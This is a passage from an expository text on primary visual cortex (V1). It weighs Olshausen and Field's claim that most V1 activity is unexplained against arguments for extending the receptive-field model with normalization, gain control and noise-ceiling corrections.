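$E$ is the state of the environment and $D$ is the data from the eyes. $P(D \mid E)$ is the probability that that environment would produce these data, and $P(E)$ is the prior probability of that environment.

A patch with a light side and a dark side could show the edge of a shadow or the outline of an object. If both are equally common and equally likely to produce the patch, each has a probability of one half given the patch alone. If the same texture also continues across the border, and this happens nine times as often with shadows as with outlines, the probability of a shadow rises to 0.9. That evidence lies outside the patch, so a neuron needs information from beyond its receptive field to signal an outline. On this view, the connections within V1 and those back to it from higher areas carry that information.

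Sparse coding is a simple case of the same scheme, in which the unknown causes are the coefficients $a_i$ and the data are the image $I$. Suppose the residual is Gaussian noise and each coefficient has prior probability proportional to $e^{-S(a_i)}$, which favours values near zero. Then the negative logarithm of $P(a \mid I)$ is, up to a constant, the quantity $E$ that Olshausen and Field's 1996 procedure minimized. The squared error measures how badly the causes fit the image, and the sparsity penalty measures how improbable they were before the image was seen. Minimizing their sum therefore finds the most probable explanation of the image.

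The procedure can run as a network in which each unit changes its activity by

$$\tau\,\frac{da_i}{dt} = b_i - \sum_j C_{ij}\,a_j - S'(a_i) .$$

Here $b_i$ is the match between the image and the unit's own element. $C_{ij}$ measures how much elements $i$ and $j$ overlap, so the sum subtracts what the active units already account for. $S'$, the slope of the penalty, pushes the activity towards zero, and $\tau$ sets how fast the activity changes. A linear receptive-field model of this network would capture only $b_i$, one of the three terms.

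Olshausen extended the model to moving images by training it on a nature documentary, using 200 elements that each cover 12 by 12 pixels and seven frames. The trained model represents a film as a series of brief, isolated events. He also suggested pairing the elements, so that V1 neurons would represent both the strength of a pattern and its exact position within the field. The energy model of a complex cell keeps only the strength.

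The proposal fits the sampling argument. If V1 has far more neurons than inputs and uses few of them at a time, most neurons will be silent most of the time, and an electrode will tend to miss them. But Olshausen's slides give no figure for how much of a recorded V1 neuron's variance the inference model predicts. The proposal therefore explains why receptive-field models might fail, but does not yet show that the inference model would do better.

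### What the product leaves out

Multiplying 40 percent by 30 or 40 percent treats every unsampled neuron as completely unexplained. Let $s$ be the share of neurons sampled, $v_s$ the share of variance that models explain in them and $v_u$ the share they would explain in the rest. The total is

$$s\,v_s + (1-s)\,v_u .$$

Olshausen and Field's product is this expression with $v_u = 0$. With $s = 0.4$ and $v_s = 0.35$, it gives 14 percent explained. If the standard model worked equally well on the unsampled neurons, 35 percent would be explained and 65 percent unexplained. If it worked half as well on them, about 75 percent would be unexplained. Nobody had measured $v_u$, so zero fairly represents what scientists had shown, but it is probably a poor estimate of how well their models would do. Olshausen's 2005 phrase "as much as 85%" reads most naturally as an upper limit.

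The product also counts each neuron equally, regardless of how often it fires. Under the exponential distribution from the sampling argument, the fastest 40 percent of the neurons produce about 77 percent of all spikes, so weighting by spikes would raise the explained share from 14 to 27 percent. This weighting isn't obviously better, because in a sparse code a rare spike may carry more information than a common one, as Vinje and Gallant's measurements suggest. Olshausen also uses different units in different versions of the argument. In the slides he estimates the share of the population that experimenters have characterized, while in the review by Carandini and colleagues he writes of the share of neuron types. If the quiet neurons belong to the same types as the active ones, experimenters may have characterized nearly all the types after finding only 40 percent of the cells.

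Explaining V1's function is also different from predicting its activity. A model could predict every spike in V1 without revealing how the activity helps an animal see surfaces. A theory might also be right about the purpose of V1 but predict individual neurons badly, because it leaves out the details that set each cell's firing rate. Olshausen's objection about outlines concerns purpose, so no improvement in the variance figure would answer it. The 85 percent measures how much of the population's firing scientists could not yet predict, on the pessimistic assumption about unsampled cells.

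Even the 30 to 40 percent depended on which models researchers had tried by 2005. Carandini and colleagues noted in their joint conclusions that nobody seemed to have built a V1 model that included many of the known dynamic nonlinearities, such as surround suppression, and tested it on complex films.

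## The argument that the receptive field model is sound but incomplete

Several physiologists who worked with the standard model agreed that it predicted responses to natural films poorly, but they disagreed with Olshausen and Field about why. They thought that the linear filter was the right first stage and that the models under test lacked mechanisms experimenters had already found. Nicole Rust and Anthony Movshon of New York University, in *In praise of artifice* (2005), called it a fallacy that 40 years of work had failed to capture important aspects of V1 neurons, and called it a second fallacy that simple laboratory stimuli were to blame. Valerio Mante, David Tolhurst and Yang Dan supplied much of the evidence for the missing mechanisms in the review by Carandini and colleagues.

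Their argument concerns only the neurons that experimenters have recorded. Even if better models explained all the explainable variance in those neurons, that would not change Olshausen's estimate that experimenters miss 60 percent of the cells.

### Gain control in the LGN

Mante's work on the LGN gives an example of a successful repair to the receptive field model. An LGN neuron becomes less sensitive and reacts faster when the brightness or contrast in its part of the visual field rises, an adjustment called gain control. A linear filter has fixed weights, so a filter measured at low contrast predicts responses that are too large and too slow at high contrast. The neuron adjusts within about a tenth of a second. Gain control probably matters a great deal in natural vision, because each eye movement can bring the receptive field onto a much brighter or darker region.

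Mante measured these effects with gratings, built them into a model, and tested it on clips from Disney's *Tarzan* and on films from a camera on the head of a cat roaming through a forest. The model and the plain linear filter he compared it with had the same two free parameters, the neuron's spontaneous and maximum firing rates. The linear filter captured the timing of the responses but not their size. The model with gain control came closer, since it tended to raise the predictions for the dark cartoon and lower them for the bright forest. However, the neuron's responses were more abrupt than the model's.

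Mante fixed the added parts before showing the films, so the more complicated model had no extra freedom to fit the responses to them. His result shows that parts measured with gratings can improve predictions for films. It is weaker evidence about V1, where Olshausen's objection was that the linear filter misses some events entirely, in addition to getting the size of others wrong.

### Divisive normalization

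The simplest way to improve the receptive field model in V1 is to add a spike threshold. A simple cell's filter predicts its preferred orientation well but overestimates its response to other orientations. Suppose the filter gives 10 for a grating at the preferred orientation and 5 for a tilted one. With a threshold of 4, the responses become 6 and 1, so the tilted grating produces a sixth of the best response instead of half. Recordings from inside simple cells support this account, because the voltage before the threshold is applied follows the filter's broader tuning.

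A threshold does not explain two other failures. A simple cell's response levels off, or saturates, at high contrast. Its response to a preferred grating also drops when the experimenter superimposes a second grating, even one that has no visible effect on the cell when shown alone. An output curve that flattens at the top could reproduce the saturation but not the suppression, because if the second grating adds nothing to the filter's output, the curve gets the same input and gives the same response.

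David Heeger proposed a solution in which V1 cells inhibit one another, in *Normalization of cell responses in cat striate cortex*. Each cell squares the positive part of its filter's output and divides the result by the activity of a pool of neurons whose receptive fields cover the same part of the visual field. This is divisive normalization:

$$r_i = R\,\frac{\max(0, L_i)^2}{\sigma^2 + \sum_j \max(0, L_j)^2} .$$

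$L_i$ is the cell's own filter output, and the sum runs over the pool, which includes cells of all preferred orientations. $R$ is the maximum firing rate, and $\sigma$ sets the contrast at which division begins to dominate.

Let $R$ be 100 spikes per second and $\sigma$ be 10. Suppose that the cell's filter output equals the percent contrast of a preferred grating and is zero for a grating at right angles to it, and that each grating adds its squared contrast to the pool.

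| Stimulus | Cell's squared output | Pool | Predicted spikes per second |
|---|---|---|---|
| Preferred grating, contrast 10 | 100 | 100 | 50 |
| Preferred grating, contrast 20 | 400 | 400 | 80 |
| Preferred grating, contrast 80 | 6,400 | 6,400 | 98 |
| Right-angled grating, contrast 30 | 0 | 900 | 0 |
| Preferred 10 plus right-angled 30 | 100 | 1,000 | 9 |
| Preferred 80 plus right-angled 30 | 6,400 | 7,300 | 86 |

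Raising the contrast from 20 to 80 adds only 18 spikes per second, so the response saturates. The right-angled grating evokes no response alone but cuts the response to a weak preferred grating from 50 to 9. The cell also stays selective at high contrast. A tilted grating that produces half the filter output gives a quarter of the preferred grating's response at every contrast, because both responses are divided by the same amount. If a flattening output curve caused the saturation instead, the two responses would become nearly equal at high contrast.

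Tolhurst credited normalization with correcting other errors in the receptive field model, including its predictions of the relative size of responses to moving gratings and to gratings that flicker in place. Later versions of the normalization model explained why responses come earlier at high contrast. Sawada and Petrov (2017), in *The divisive normalization model of V1 neurons*, wrote that the model had accounted for a wide range of single-cell recordings. Carandini and Heeger (2011), in *Normalization as a canonical neural computation*, proposed that the brain repeats the same operation across regions and senses.

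Heeger first attributed the division in the normalization equation to inhibition between cortical cells, but by 2002 he, Carandini and others had suggested a very different mechanism, in which the connections from the LGN weaken with use. The equation stayed roughly the same, so it describes what a V1 cell computes but not how the cell computes it.

Normalization in this form does not account for influences from outside the classical receptive field, the region in which a stimulus can drive the cell by itself, because a pattern beyond that region changes neither the cell's filter output nor the pool. Adding cells with neighbouring fields to the pool would let distant patterns suppress the response. But a larger denominator could not strengthen responses, whereas natural surroundings sometimes did in Vinje and Gallant's recordings. In 2005 Tolhurst wrote that different mechanisms seemed to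 act inside and outside the classical field, and that nobody had simple arithmetic rules for them.

### Simple cells and photographs

Smyth, Willmore and colleagues (2003), in *The Receptive-Field Organization of Simple Cells in Primary Visual Cortex of Ferrets*, tested how well the linear filter alone predicts responses to natural images. They flashed photographs for a tenth of a second to anaesthetized ferrets and recorded from simple cells. Tolhurst, one of the team, described one cell in detail in the 2005 review. The team mapped its receptive field with small bright and dark squares and fitted the map by eye with a Gabor function, a striped patch that fades towards its edges. They used this function, without a threshold or normalization, to predict the cell's responses to 500 photographs, each shown ten times. They counted spikes during a photograph as positive responses and spikes after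 its removal as negative ones.

The correlation between the predictions and the averaged responses was 0.73, so the filter explained about 53 percent of the variance of those averages. The photograph that evoked by far the strongest response contained the border that the map had predicted, slightly off horizontal, but with light and dark reversed, so the cell fired when the photograph disappeared.

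This was the best-predicted cell in the study, so 53 percent is the highest share, and it would be smaller on single trials. But a filter drawn by eye with no output curve is a crude version of the standard model, and a fitted threshold might have raised the share. Tolhurst concluded that the linear model conveys the gist of the responses, and he saw little sign that nonlinear effects could fundamentally change which patterns activate a simple cell.

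Smyth and colleagues supported that conclusion by estimating receptive fields from the responses to photographs and comparing them with the cells' responses to gratings. Across cells, the predicted and measured values had a correlation of 0.96 for the best orientation and 0.89 for the best spacing of stripes. When they predicted the responses to the photographs, they found that a cell's output grew faster than the filter's sum and that patterns outside the classical receptive field affected it. A linear filter can therefore identify a cell's preferences correctly and still predict its firing poorly. Tolhurst argues mainly from how well the model identifies preferences, while Olshausen argues mainly from how well it predicts firing. Because the photographs were still, the experiment did not test the responses to changing scenes that worried Olshausen most.

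### Spike-triggered covariance

Complex cells need a different method, because their responses to light and dark cancel in the average image before a spike. Spike-triggered covariance looks instead at how much the images before spikes vary. Suppose a random sequence contains a certain striped pattern with strength −2, −1, 0, 1 or 2, equally often, where a negative strength means that light and dark are swapped. The average strength is 0 and the variance is 2. A cell that squares its filter's output fires 4, 1, 0, 1 and 4 spikes to the five strengths. The average strength before a spike is still 0, but the variance rises to

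$$\frac{4 \cdot 4 + 1 \cdot 1 + 0 \cdot 0 + 1 \cdot 1 + 4 \cdot 4}{10} = 3.4 .$$

If a second pattern suppresses the cell, so that the cell fires 0, 3, 4, 3 and 0 spikes at the same five strengths, the variance before spikes falls to 0.6. The method searches all possible patterns for those whose variance before spikes differs from what random spike times would produce, so it finds both the patterns that excite a cell and those that suppress it.

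Jon Touryan, Dan and their colleagues applied this method to complex cells in the cat's V1. For most cells, they found two striped patterns, each like a simple cell's receptive field, with similar spacing and with stripes offset by about a quarter of a cycle. The cells fired more as either pattern grew stronger, regardless of which stripes were light and which were dark. This is the energy model, which the experimenters had not built into the analysis. The patterns also predicted the cells' responses to gratings, with an average error of 3.6 degrees for the best orientation and 6.3 degrees for the width of the tuning curve.

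Dan cautioned that the agreement was not entirely surprising, because a method based on variance is especially suited to finding a model that squares its filters. In monkeys, Rust, Movshon and their colleagues found that some complex cells had additional excitatory filters, as if each cell combined several subunits at slightly different positions. Some also had suppressive filters, which mainly divided the excitatory response, as normalization would. The extra filters may reflect a difference between species or just the amount of data, since longer recordings reveal weaker filters.

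On natural images, the filters from spike-triggered covariance predicted the responses of the cat's complex cells consistently better than a single linear filter. But for most cells the predictions fell far below the noise ceiling. Dan listed possible causes, including filters that the analysis missed for lack of data, adaptation to contrast, gain control and context from outside the receptive field. Each would be a missing part of an otherwise sound model, but the experiment did not show how much each contributed.

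### The new standard model

Rust and Movshon assembled such parts into what they called the new standard model. It adds five elements to the older filter and energy models:

- more filters than the one or two of the older models, with output curves of any shape
- gain controls for brightness, contrast and the timing of responses
- adaptation to contrast over a longer period
- suppression and other influences from outside the classical receptive field
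- a more realistic mechanism for generating spikes, which matters on scales below about 50 milliseconds

They pointed out that researchers had discovered all five with artificial stimuli such as bars and gratings. In their view, the tests on natural scenes had used variants of the old model, so the poor scores were unsurprising. They also stated that nobody had shown a V1 response to natural stimuli that the new model fails to capture.

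That last claim is weak support, because they conceded in the same article that no method existed for measuring all the parts in a single cell, so nobody could have fitted the full model and found a counterexample. Gallant also described the tests on natural scenes differently. He said the model his group fitted to natural films in 2004 could approximate contrast gain control and influences from outside the receptive field, though it still explained only about 20 percent of the total variance. He thought its main defect was that it treated time linearly, and he expected a substantial gain from correcting this, based on results he had not yet published.

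The parts have also proved hard to complete. Snow, Coen-Cagli and Schwartz wrote in *Adaptation in the visual cortex* (2017) that the field still lacked a comprehensive model to predict when, and how strongly, natural stimuli would trigger adaptation.

### Simple or natural stimuli

Both sides accepted that a model of V1 must predict responses to natural scenes, but they disagreed about whether experimenters should also use natural scenes to build it. Those who preferred to build with simple stimuli cited Alan Hodgkin and Andrew Huxley, who held the voltage across a nerve cell's membrane at chosen levels to work out how the cell produces its electrical impulse. Carandini and colleagues remarked in their joint conclusions that injecting a natural-looking current would have been unlikely to yield Hodgkin and Huxley's equations.

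Rust and Movshon also had a technical objection to using natural images. Suppose a neuron responds only to the brightness at point A, and that in photographs this has a correlation of 0.9 with the brightness at a neighbouring point B. If A is one unit brighter than average before a spike, B will on average be 0.9 units brighter, although B has no effect on the neuron. A researcher can remove such correlations if the neuron is linear, but otherwise the correction depends on assumptions about the mechanism that the researcher wants to discover. Dan noted that the correction also amplifies noise in fine detail, because photographs contain little of it.

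The critics' reply starts from the nonlinearity that both sides acknowledge. A neuron's response could be the product of the brightness of two bars, each measured from zero. Either bar alone would then give no response at any contrast, so an experimenter who tested only single bars would conclude that the cell is silent. Experimenters can also test pairs of bars, as Movshon himself did in the 1970s to find the subunits of complex cells. But 64 positions give 2,016 pairs and 41,664 triples, and Olshausen and Field bet that natural scenes contain the combinations that matter.

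Gallant's group estimated each neuron's filter from random gratings, rapid sequences of natural images and films that imitated natural viewing. A filter predicted responses to the class of stimuli it was estimated from better than responses to the others. The excitatory part stayed fairly stable across the spatial patterns, while the suppressive part changed in complicated ways. These results fit both the critics' suspicion that gratings give an incomplete picture and the new standard model, in which adaptation and gain control would change the apparent filter whenever the stimuli change.

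The Hodgkin–Huxley comparison is therefore less decisive than it looks. Hodgkin and Huxley succeeded partly because they controlled voltage, the variable that governs the membrane. The two sides disagree about what the equivalent variables are for a V1 neuron. If a few filters and a local measure of contrast determine the response, gratings are the efficient way to study them. But if the response depends on particular arrangements of contours and surfaces, an experimenter using gratings may never find the relevant variable.

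Rust and Movshon thought natural stimuli might be the best or only way to begin in higher visual areas, where nobody knows the circuitry, but that V1 research had passed that stage. Dan, whose work on complex cells supports the incomplete-model reading, disagreed about method. Felsen and Dan (2005) argued in *A natural approach to studying vision*, published in the same issue of *Nature Neuroscience*, that understanding sensory coding requires knowing how neurons respond to natural stimuli. A researcher can therefore believe the filters are sound without being committed to building models from gratings.

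Rust and Movshon also objected to deriving V1's properties from the statistics of natural images, as sparse coding does. These derivations assume that the brain has a particular goal, but nobody knows what its goal is. Different goals lead to different detailed predictions, and most of the results resemble only the old model's simple cells. Sparse coding might still explain why V1 has striped receptive fields, but if Rust and Movshon are right, we can't conclude from a resemblance in shape that sparseness is the brain's goal.

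### Whether the model can fail

Hubel and Wiesel defined simple cells partly by whether a map of the cell's receptive field predicts its responses to other shapes. Tolhurst pointed out that this definition, taken literally, would reclassify any simple cell that fails the test as a complex cell. Scientists would then be "bound to understand simple cells", because any cell whose responses the map failed to predict would no longer count as simple.

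Relabelling the neurons that the linear model fails to predict makes the model true of simple cells by definition, but the share of V1 that the models predict stays the same. The more neurons fail, the fewer simple cells remain, and the claim that linear filters describe about half of V1 becomes false. The energy model must then predict the relabelled neurons, but it can also fail, as it did on Dan's natural images.

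Tolhurst did not rely on this protection, since he doubted that the two classes are separate. The LGN cells that feed a simple cell can't fire below zero, so a dark spot in a region that prefers light can remove excitation but can't subtract from the total. The cell can add up light and dark linearly only if inhibition does the subtracting. If that inhibition varies in strength, cells will range gradually from nearly linear to plainly complex. Tolhurst concluded that the failure of the linear model is an irritation for modellers who want elegant code and need not be a failure to understand the cortex. Chirimuuta, in *Prediction versus Understanding in Computationally Enhanced Neuroscience*, argues more generally that understanding trades off against predictive accuracy. If so, a two-filter model may be worth keeping even after a less intelligible model predicts better. That is a good reason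 to keep using the model, but it does not show that the model is nearly complete.

The new standard model raises a harder problem because it allows any number of filters and any rule for combining them. With one filter for each point of the image and an unrestricted rule, it could reproduce any response that depends only on the image. No such response could then count against the model, so we would learn nothing about V1 by calling it sound. The claim is informative only if the filters are few and the added parts work the same way for every stimulus.

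Mante's LGN procedure would test that claim in V1. An experimenter would measure each part of the model with artificial stimuli, fix its settings, then predict the responses to a film and judge the predictions against the noise ceiling. Rust and Movshon argued that if a complete model failed such a test, researchers should return to artificial stimuli to find the missing machinery. That is reasonable, but it means that one failure would lead them to add a part and keep the framework. An added part counts in the model's favour if it also predicts something it was not introduced to explain. Normalization did so when it accounted for the relative responses to moving and flickering gratings as well as for saturation and suppression.

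## How much of a V1 response any visual model could predict

Olshausen and his critics disagreed about why models predicted V1 responses to natural films so poorly, but both sides scored models by the share of variance they explained. That score depends on whether the denominator is the total or the explainable variance. Carandini and colleagues admitted in their joint conclusions that they had no agreed measure. Some of them had reported correlations, some the share of total variance and some the share of explainable variance. They thought the measures that allow for noise were the most reasonable. These measures require an estimate of how much of the response repeats when the same stimulus is shown again.

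### Estimating the ceiling from repeats

When an experimenter averages $R$ responses to each image, some noise survives in the averages:

$$\text{variance of the averages} = V_\mu + \frac{V_\varepsilon}{R} .$$

$V_\mu$ is the explainable variance and $V_\varepsilon$ is the noise variance of a single trial. The experimenter estimates $V_\varepsilon$ from the scatter of the $R$ responses around their average, then estimates $V_\mu$ by subtracting $V_\varepsilon/R$ from the variance of the averages. The noise ceiling for averaged responses is this estimate of $V_\mu$ divided by the variance of the averages.

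The neuron in the earlier example has an explainable variance of 5 and a noise variance of 5. With two repeats, its average responses have a variance of 7.5, so an experimenter who skips the subtraction overstates the explainable variance by half. With 20 repeats, the overstatement is only 5 percent. The noise estimate also needs a correction when repeats are few, because responses lie closer to their own average than to the neuron's true mean. Experimenters therefore divide the summed squared deviations by $R-1$ instead of $R$. With two repeats, dividing by $R$ would halve the noise estimate to 2.5 and leave the explainable variance at 6.25 after the subtraction.

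Even after a correct subtraction, dividing by the estimate of $V_\mu$ introduces another bias, because the estimate is right on average but varies around the true value. If the true explainable variance is 4 and a model captures 2, the model's share is 50 percent. If the estimates come out at 2 for half of such neurons and 6 for the other half, the shares are 100 and 33 percent, which average 67. Using few repeats can therefore make a model look better than it is. A neuron whose estimate falls near zero can give a share far above 100 percent, but dropping such neurons leaves a sample of unusually reliable ones.

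The ceiling also depends on the length of the window in which spikes are counted. Suppose a neuron fires at an average of 10 spikes per second for half of the images and 30 for the other half, and its spikes follow a Poisson process, so the variance of a spike count equals its mean. Over 100 milliseconds, the expected counts are 1 and 3. The explainable variance is 1 and the noise variance is 2, so the single-trial ceiling is 33 percent. Over 14 milliseconds, the ceiling is under 7 percent. Carandini and colleagues listed the lack of an agreed timescale, along with the use of different stimuli, as an obstacle to comparing models.

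### Two models of monkey V1

David and Gallant (2005), in *Predicting neuronal responses during natural vision*, corrected for noise in recordings from 72 V1 neurons of two awake macaques. The monkeys held their gaze on a point while a film played over the neuron's receptive field and its surroundings. The film imitated natural viewing, as Vinje and Gallant's had. David and Gallant fitted their models to about 90 percent of each neuron's data and tested them on the rest, the responses to 5 to 10 seconds of film shown repeatedly.

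Both models predict the firing in each 14-millisecond step from the preceding fifth of a second of film, and both end in a threshold. The linear model weights the brightness at each point. The Fourier power model first measures the strength of the stripes at every orientation and spacing in each frame, discarding their positions, and then weights those strengths. It is a looser version of the energy model, because several orientations and spacings can excite or suppress the neuron and the weights can change over time.

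The two models did well on different cells. For one neuron, the linear model explained 29 percent of the variance and the Fourier power model 14 percent, as one would expect of a simple cell. For another, the linear model explained 3 percent and the Fourier power model 37 percent, which suggests a complex cell. On average across all 72 neurons, the linear model explained 13 percent and the Fourier power model 19 percent. The Fourier power model was significantly better for 31 neurons and the linear model for 11.

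These percentages refer to responses averaged over a limited number of repeats, so the responses still contain noise. David and Gallant removed its effect by extrapolation. Let $P$ be the variance that the model captures and $M$ the number of repeats. The explained share is

$$\rho^2 = \frac{P}{V_\mu + V_\varepsilon/M}, \qquad\text{so}\qquad \frac{1}{\rho^2} = \frac{V_\mu}{P} + \frac{V_\varepsilon}{P}\cdot\frac{1}{M} .$$

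The inverse of the share falls on a straight line when plotted against $1/M$. An experimenter can measure the share with different numbers of repeats, fit the line and extend it to $1/M = 0$ to estimate the inverse of the share for unlimited repeats.

For the first of the two neurons, the Fourier power model explained 10 percent of the variance on a single trial, and extrapolating to unlimited trials gave 18 percent. The extrapolation line gives about 17 percent for ten repeats, but David and Gallant measured 14, so an estimate for a single neuron is rough.

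They then made a second correction, for the limited data used to fit the model, because with few data the fitted weights contain errors that worsen the predictions. The inverse of the share is again linear, this time in $1/T$, where $T$ is the number of samples. This neuron's 11,000 samples gave the 18 percent, and extending the line to unlimited samples gave 25 percent. By this formula, doubling the recording would have raised the share only to about 21 percent. They warned that the extrapolation was uncertain because the predictions were still improving when they ran out of data.

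After both corrections, the linear model explained 21 percent of the variance on average and the Fourier power model 40 percent. These averages cover only the 49 neurons with more than 2,000 samples, because the extrapolation was unreliable with fewer samples.

Correcting for noise in the test responses shows how much of the repeatable response a fitted model predicts. Correcting for limited fitting data shows how much a model of that form would predict if someone could fit it perfectly, which nobody had done. The 40 percent is therefore a generous estimate of what scientists could predict in 2005, though a fair estimate of how good the Fourier power model is in principle. Dividing the uncorrected figures by the corrected ones doesn't give the noise ceiling, because the result is 62 percent for the linear model and 48 percent for the Fourier power model, and a noise ceiling depends on the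 neurons, not the model.

David and Gallant attributed the unexplained 60 percent to nonlinear properties that the Fourier power model leaves out. Some of it may come from image information that the model never received. The films were three to four times as wide as the classical receptive field, but David and Gallant cropped them to twice the field's width and reduced each frame to 18 by 18 pixels before fitting. Any influence from outside the cropped area or from finer detail therefore counted as unexplained.

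### What the 30 to 40 percent refers to

Olshausen took the 30 to 40 percent figure used in the 85 percent estimate from *Natural Stimulus Statistics Alter the Receptive Field Structure of V1 Neurons* (David, Vinje and Gallant, 2004), and described it only as a share "of the response variance". The more flexible model in that study, which explained about 20 percent of total variance according to Gallant, kept track of where the stripes fall as well as their strength, so it could fit both simple and complex cells. The joint conclusions of the 2005 review are also unclear, because they credit such models with at least one third of "the variance" without specifying whether this is total variance.

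The 30 to 40 percent figure makes most sense as a share of explainable variance, since the only measured shares of total variance are much lower. The table combines David and Gallant's averages with Olshausen's estimate that experimenters have adequately sampled 40 percent of V1's neurons, and counts the other 60 percent as wholly unexplained, as he did.

| Model and denominator | Explained in recorded neurons | Left unexplained in V1 |
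|---|---|---|
| Linear, total variance | 13% | 95% |
| Fourier power, total variance | 19% | 92% |
| Linear, explainable variance | 21% | 92% |
| Fourier power, explainable variance | 40% | 84% |

On this reading the arithmetic stays the same, but the 85 percent is a share of V1 neurons' reliable responses to images, not of all their activity. If the models instead explained 30 to 40 percent of total variance and the noise ceiling were 50 percent, they would have captured 60 to 80 percent of what any image model could capture. The unexplained share of V1 would then fall to between 68 and 76 percent, and the models would look much better than Olshausen believed.

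Explainable variance is the right denominator for judging a model that receives only the image, while total variance is the right one for asking how much of V1's activity scientists can predict. The right denominator for Olshausen and Field's question about V1's function depends on whether the activity that varies across repeats of the same image has a function.

The unrepeatable share of V1 activity depends partly on the stimulus. *Animation of natural scene by virtual eye-movements evokes high precision* describes recordings from inside neurons in cat V1. Both the noise and the reliability of the responses varied with the statistics of the images. Natural scenes that moved as they would during eye movements evoked few spikes, and the voltage inside the cell followed nearly the same irregular course each time. If this holds generally, noise is a poor explanation for models' failures on natural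 films, because V1 responds most reproducibly to them.

### Ongoing activity before the stimulus

Researchers usually assume that responses vary from trial to trial because each is a fixed signal plus unrelated noise, which averaging removes. *Dynamics of Ongoing Activity* (Arieli, Sterkin and colleagues, 1996) tested that assumption in six anaesthetized cats. The researchers stained a patch of visual cortex two millimetres square with a dye that changes with the voltage across cell membranes, and recorded the light from it every 3.5 milliseconds with a 12 by 12 grid of sensors. An electrode in the same patch recorded the spikes of two neurons and the local field potential, a slower electrical signal from many cells. In each of 35 sessions, the cat saw the same moving grating 34 times.

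Responses to identical gratings differed by as much as the size of the average response. Much of the difference was already visible before the response began. At one site, the activity just before the response had a correlation of 0.9 with the activity 42 milliseconds after it started. Arieli and colleagues could predict the pattern on a single trial by adding the pattern just before the response to the average response. The predictions were good for tens of milliseconds, then worsened about as fast as ongoing activity normally drifts away from its earlier state.

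In his slides, Olshausen cited this experiment for the claim that ongoing population activity can account for 80 percent of "an individual V1 neuron's response variance". He probably got the figure by squaring the correlation of 0.9, which gives 81 percent. The paper gives no such figure, and its measurements don't support the claim. That correlation describes the dye signal, which mainly reflects the input to many cells at once. The spikes of single neurons were more weakly related to the earlier state, and that relation was significant in 24 of the 35 sessions.

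The other reason is that the grating was the same on all 34 trials, so none of the variation between them was repeatable. A neuron's total response variance also includes the differences between its responses to different images, so a share of the trial-to-trial variation is not a share of the total. For a neuron with a single-trial ceiling of 50 percent, an ongoing state that accounted for 81 percent of the noise would account for about 40 percent of the total. That 40 percent would lie above the noise ceiling, beyond what any image model can predict, so it could not explain why models fail to predict the repeatable part.

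Arieli and colleagues found that the response simply adds to the activity already under way in the cortex. Slow activity changes little in 42 milliseconds, so their correlation alone does not show that the earlier state changes how V1 processes the image. It does show that neighbouring neurons vary together, so averaging over them would not remove the variation. Arieli and colleagues also cited evidence from an awake macaque that ongoing activity before a reaching movement predicted the animal's reaction time, so the activity probably matters for behaviour.

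### Shared changes in gain

In *Partitioning neuronal variability*, Goris, Movshon and Simoncelli (2014) modelled a neuron's firing rate as the product of two factors. The first is the drive from the stimulus, which a receptive field model predicts. The second is a gain that rises and falls for reasons unrelated to the stimulus, such as arousal, attention and adaptation. Spikes then occur at random at the resulting rate.

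If $f$ is the expected spike count for an image at average gain, and the gain has a mean of 1 and a variance of $\sigma^2$, the variance of the count over repeated trials is

$$\text{variance} = f + \sigma^2 f^2 .$$

The first term is the variance from random spiking, and the second is the variance from changes in the gain. Suppose $\sigma^2 = 0.1$, so that the gain typically differs from its average by about 30 percent. If the image evokes 1 spike on average, the variance is 1.1 and the gain accounts for 9 percent of it. At 10 spikes the variance is 20, and the gain accounts for half. At 40 spikes it is 200, and the gain accounts for 80 percent. Random spiking therefore accounts for a smaller share of the variance when an image drives the cell more strongly.

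Goris and colleagues found that the gain fluctuations were correlated over time and between neurons, and that they grew stronger along the visual pathway. The fluctuations extended across wide areas of V1, while the randomness of spiking was more local. Goris and colleagues concluded that much of the variability of sensory neurons comes from these changes in excitability. Rupasinghe, Charles and Pillow later refined the model in *Continuous partitioning of neuronal variability*. They let the gain change continuously during a response and applied the model to spikes from the LGN, V1 and the later visual areas V2 and MT.

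A shared gain alone may not explain the variability. Lin, Okun and colleagues (2015) analysed simultaneous recordings of many neurons in visual cortex and needed two shared signals, a gain that scales every neuron's drive equally and an offset that adds a different amount to each neuron. The balance between the two could change over time. Their model combines the multiplicative gain that Goris and colleagues proposed with the additive effect that Arieli and colleagues found in the dye signal.

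These models describe the fluctuations better than they explain their causes. Ecker and Tolias (2014), commenting on the work of Goris and colleagues, asked whether the variability is noise from the workings of neural circuits or meaningful signals that nobody yet understands. *Attention stabilizes the shared gain of V4 populations*, a study of a visual area beyond V1, lists wakefulness, reward, expectations and signals from higher areas as possible causes. If attention steadies the gain, as the title states, at least part of the fluctuation depends on what the animal is doing.

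### Three remainders

The response of a neuron to image $i$ on trial $j$ can be written to include all these parts:

$$r_{ij} = g_j\,\big(m_i + d_i\big) + h_j + n_{ij} .$$

Here $m_i$ is the response that a model predicts from the image, and $d_i$ is the part of the image-driven response that it misses. The gain $g_j$ and the offset $h_j$ describe structured activity that the image does not cause. The term $n_{ij}$ is measurement noise, which includes random spiking and recording errors.

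Only $d_i$ counts directly against an account of V1 in terms of visual features. Such an account specifies which images make a neuron fire, and it can be right even if the neuron's response to the same image varies between trials. Averaging over repeats removes most of the noise and fluctuations in state, so the experimenter can compare the average with $m_i$. David and Gallant's missing 60 percent is an estimate of the variance of $d_i$ as a share of the explainable variance.

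Repeats can't separate the animal's state from the noise, since both change between trials. An experimenter has to record many neurons at once and look for shared fluctuations, or measure the state independently. Even shared fluctuations may come from the image, because an eye movement shifts it for all nearby neurons. David and Gallant's monkeys could move their eyes up to 0.35 degrees from the fixation point without ending the trial. The simple cell in their first example preferred gratings of about 0.7 cycles per degree, so 0.35 degrees is a quarter of a cycle, enough to take a linear filter's output from its peak to zero. An experimenter who does not correct for these movements counts the resulting changes in response as unrepeatable, although the image on the retina caused them.

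Slow adaptation can cause the same error. David and Gallant showed segments of film in random order, so a segment could follow different segments on different trials. If a neuron was still adapted to the previous segment, its response would vary between repeats because of what the animal had just seen. Both effects make the explainable variance look smaller than it is and the models look better.

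The structured activity bears on a different part of the feature-detector theory, Barlow's idea that a high firing rate means high certainty that a neuron's pattern is present. If the gain varies, a drive of 10 at a gain of 1.2 and a drive of 12 at a gain of 1 both produce a rate of 12, so a later area cannot determine from the rate alone how strongly the pattern is present. But a gain common to all neurons leaves the ratios of their rates unchanged, so the neurons can still act as feature detectors. If two detectors fire at 10 and 5 spikes per second, a gain of 1.2 changes the rates to 12 and 6, and a later area that compares them can still detect that the first pattern matches twice as well.

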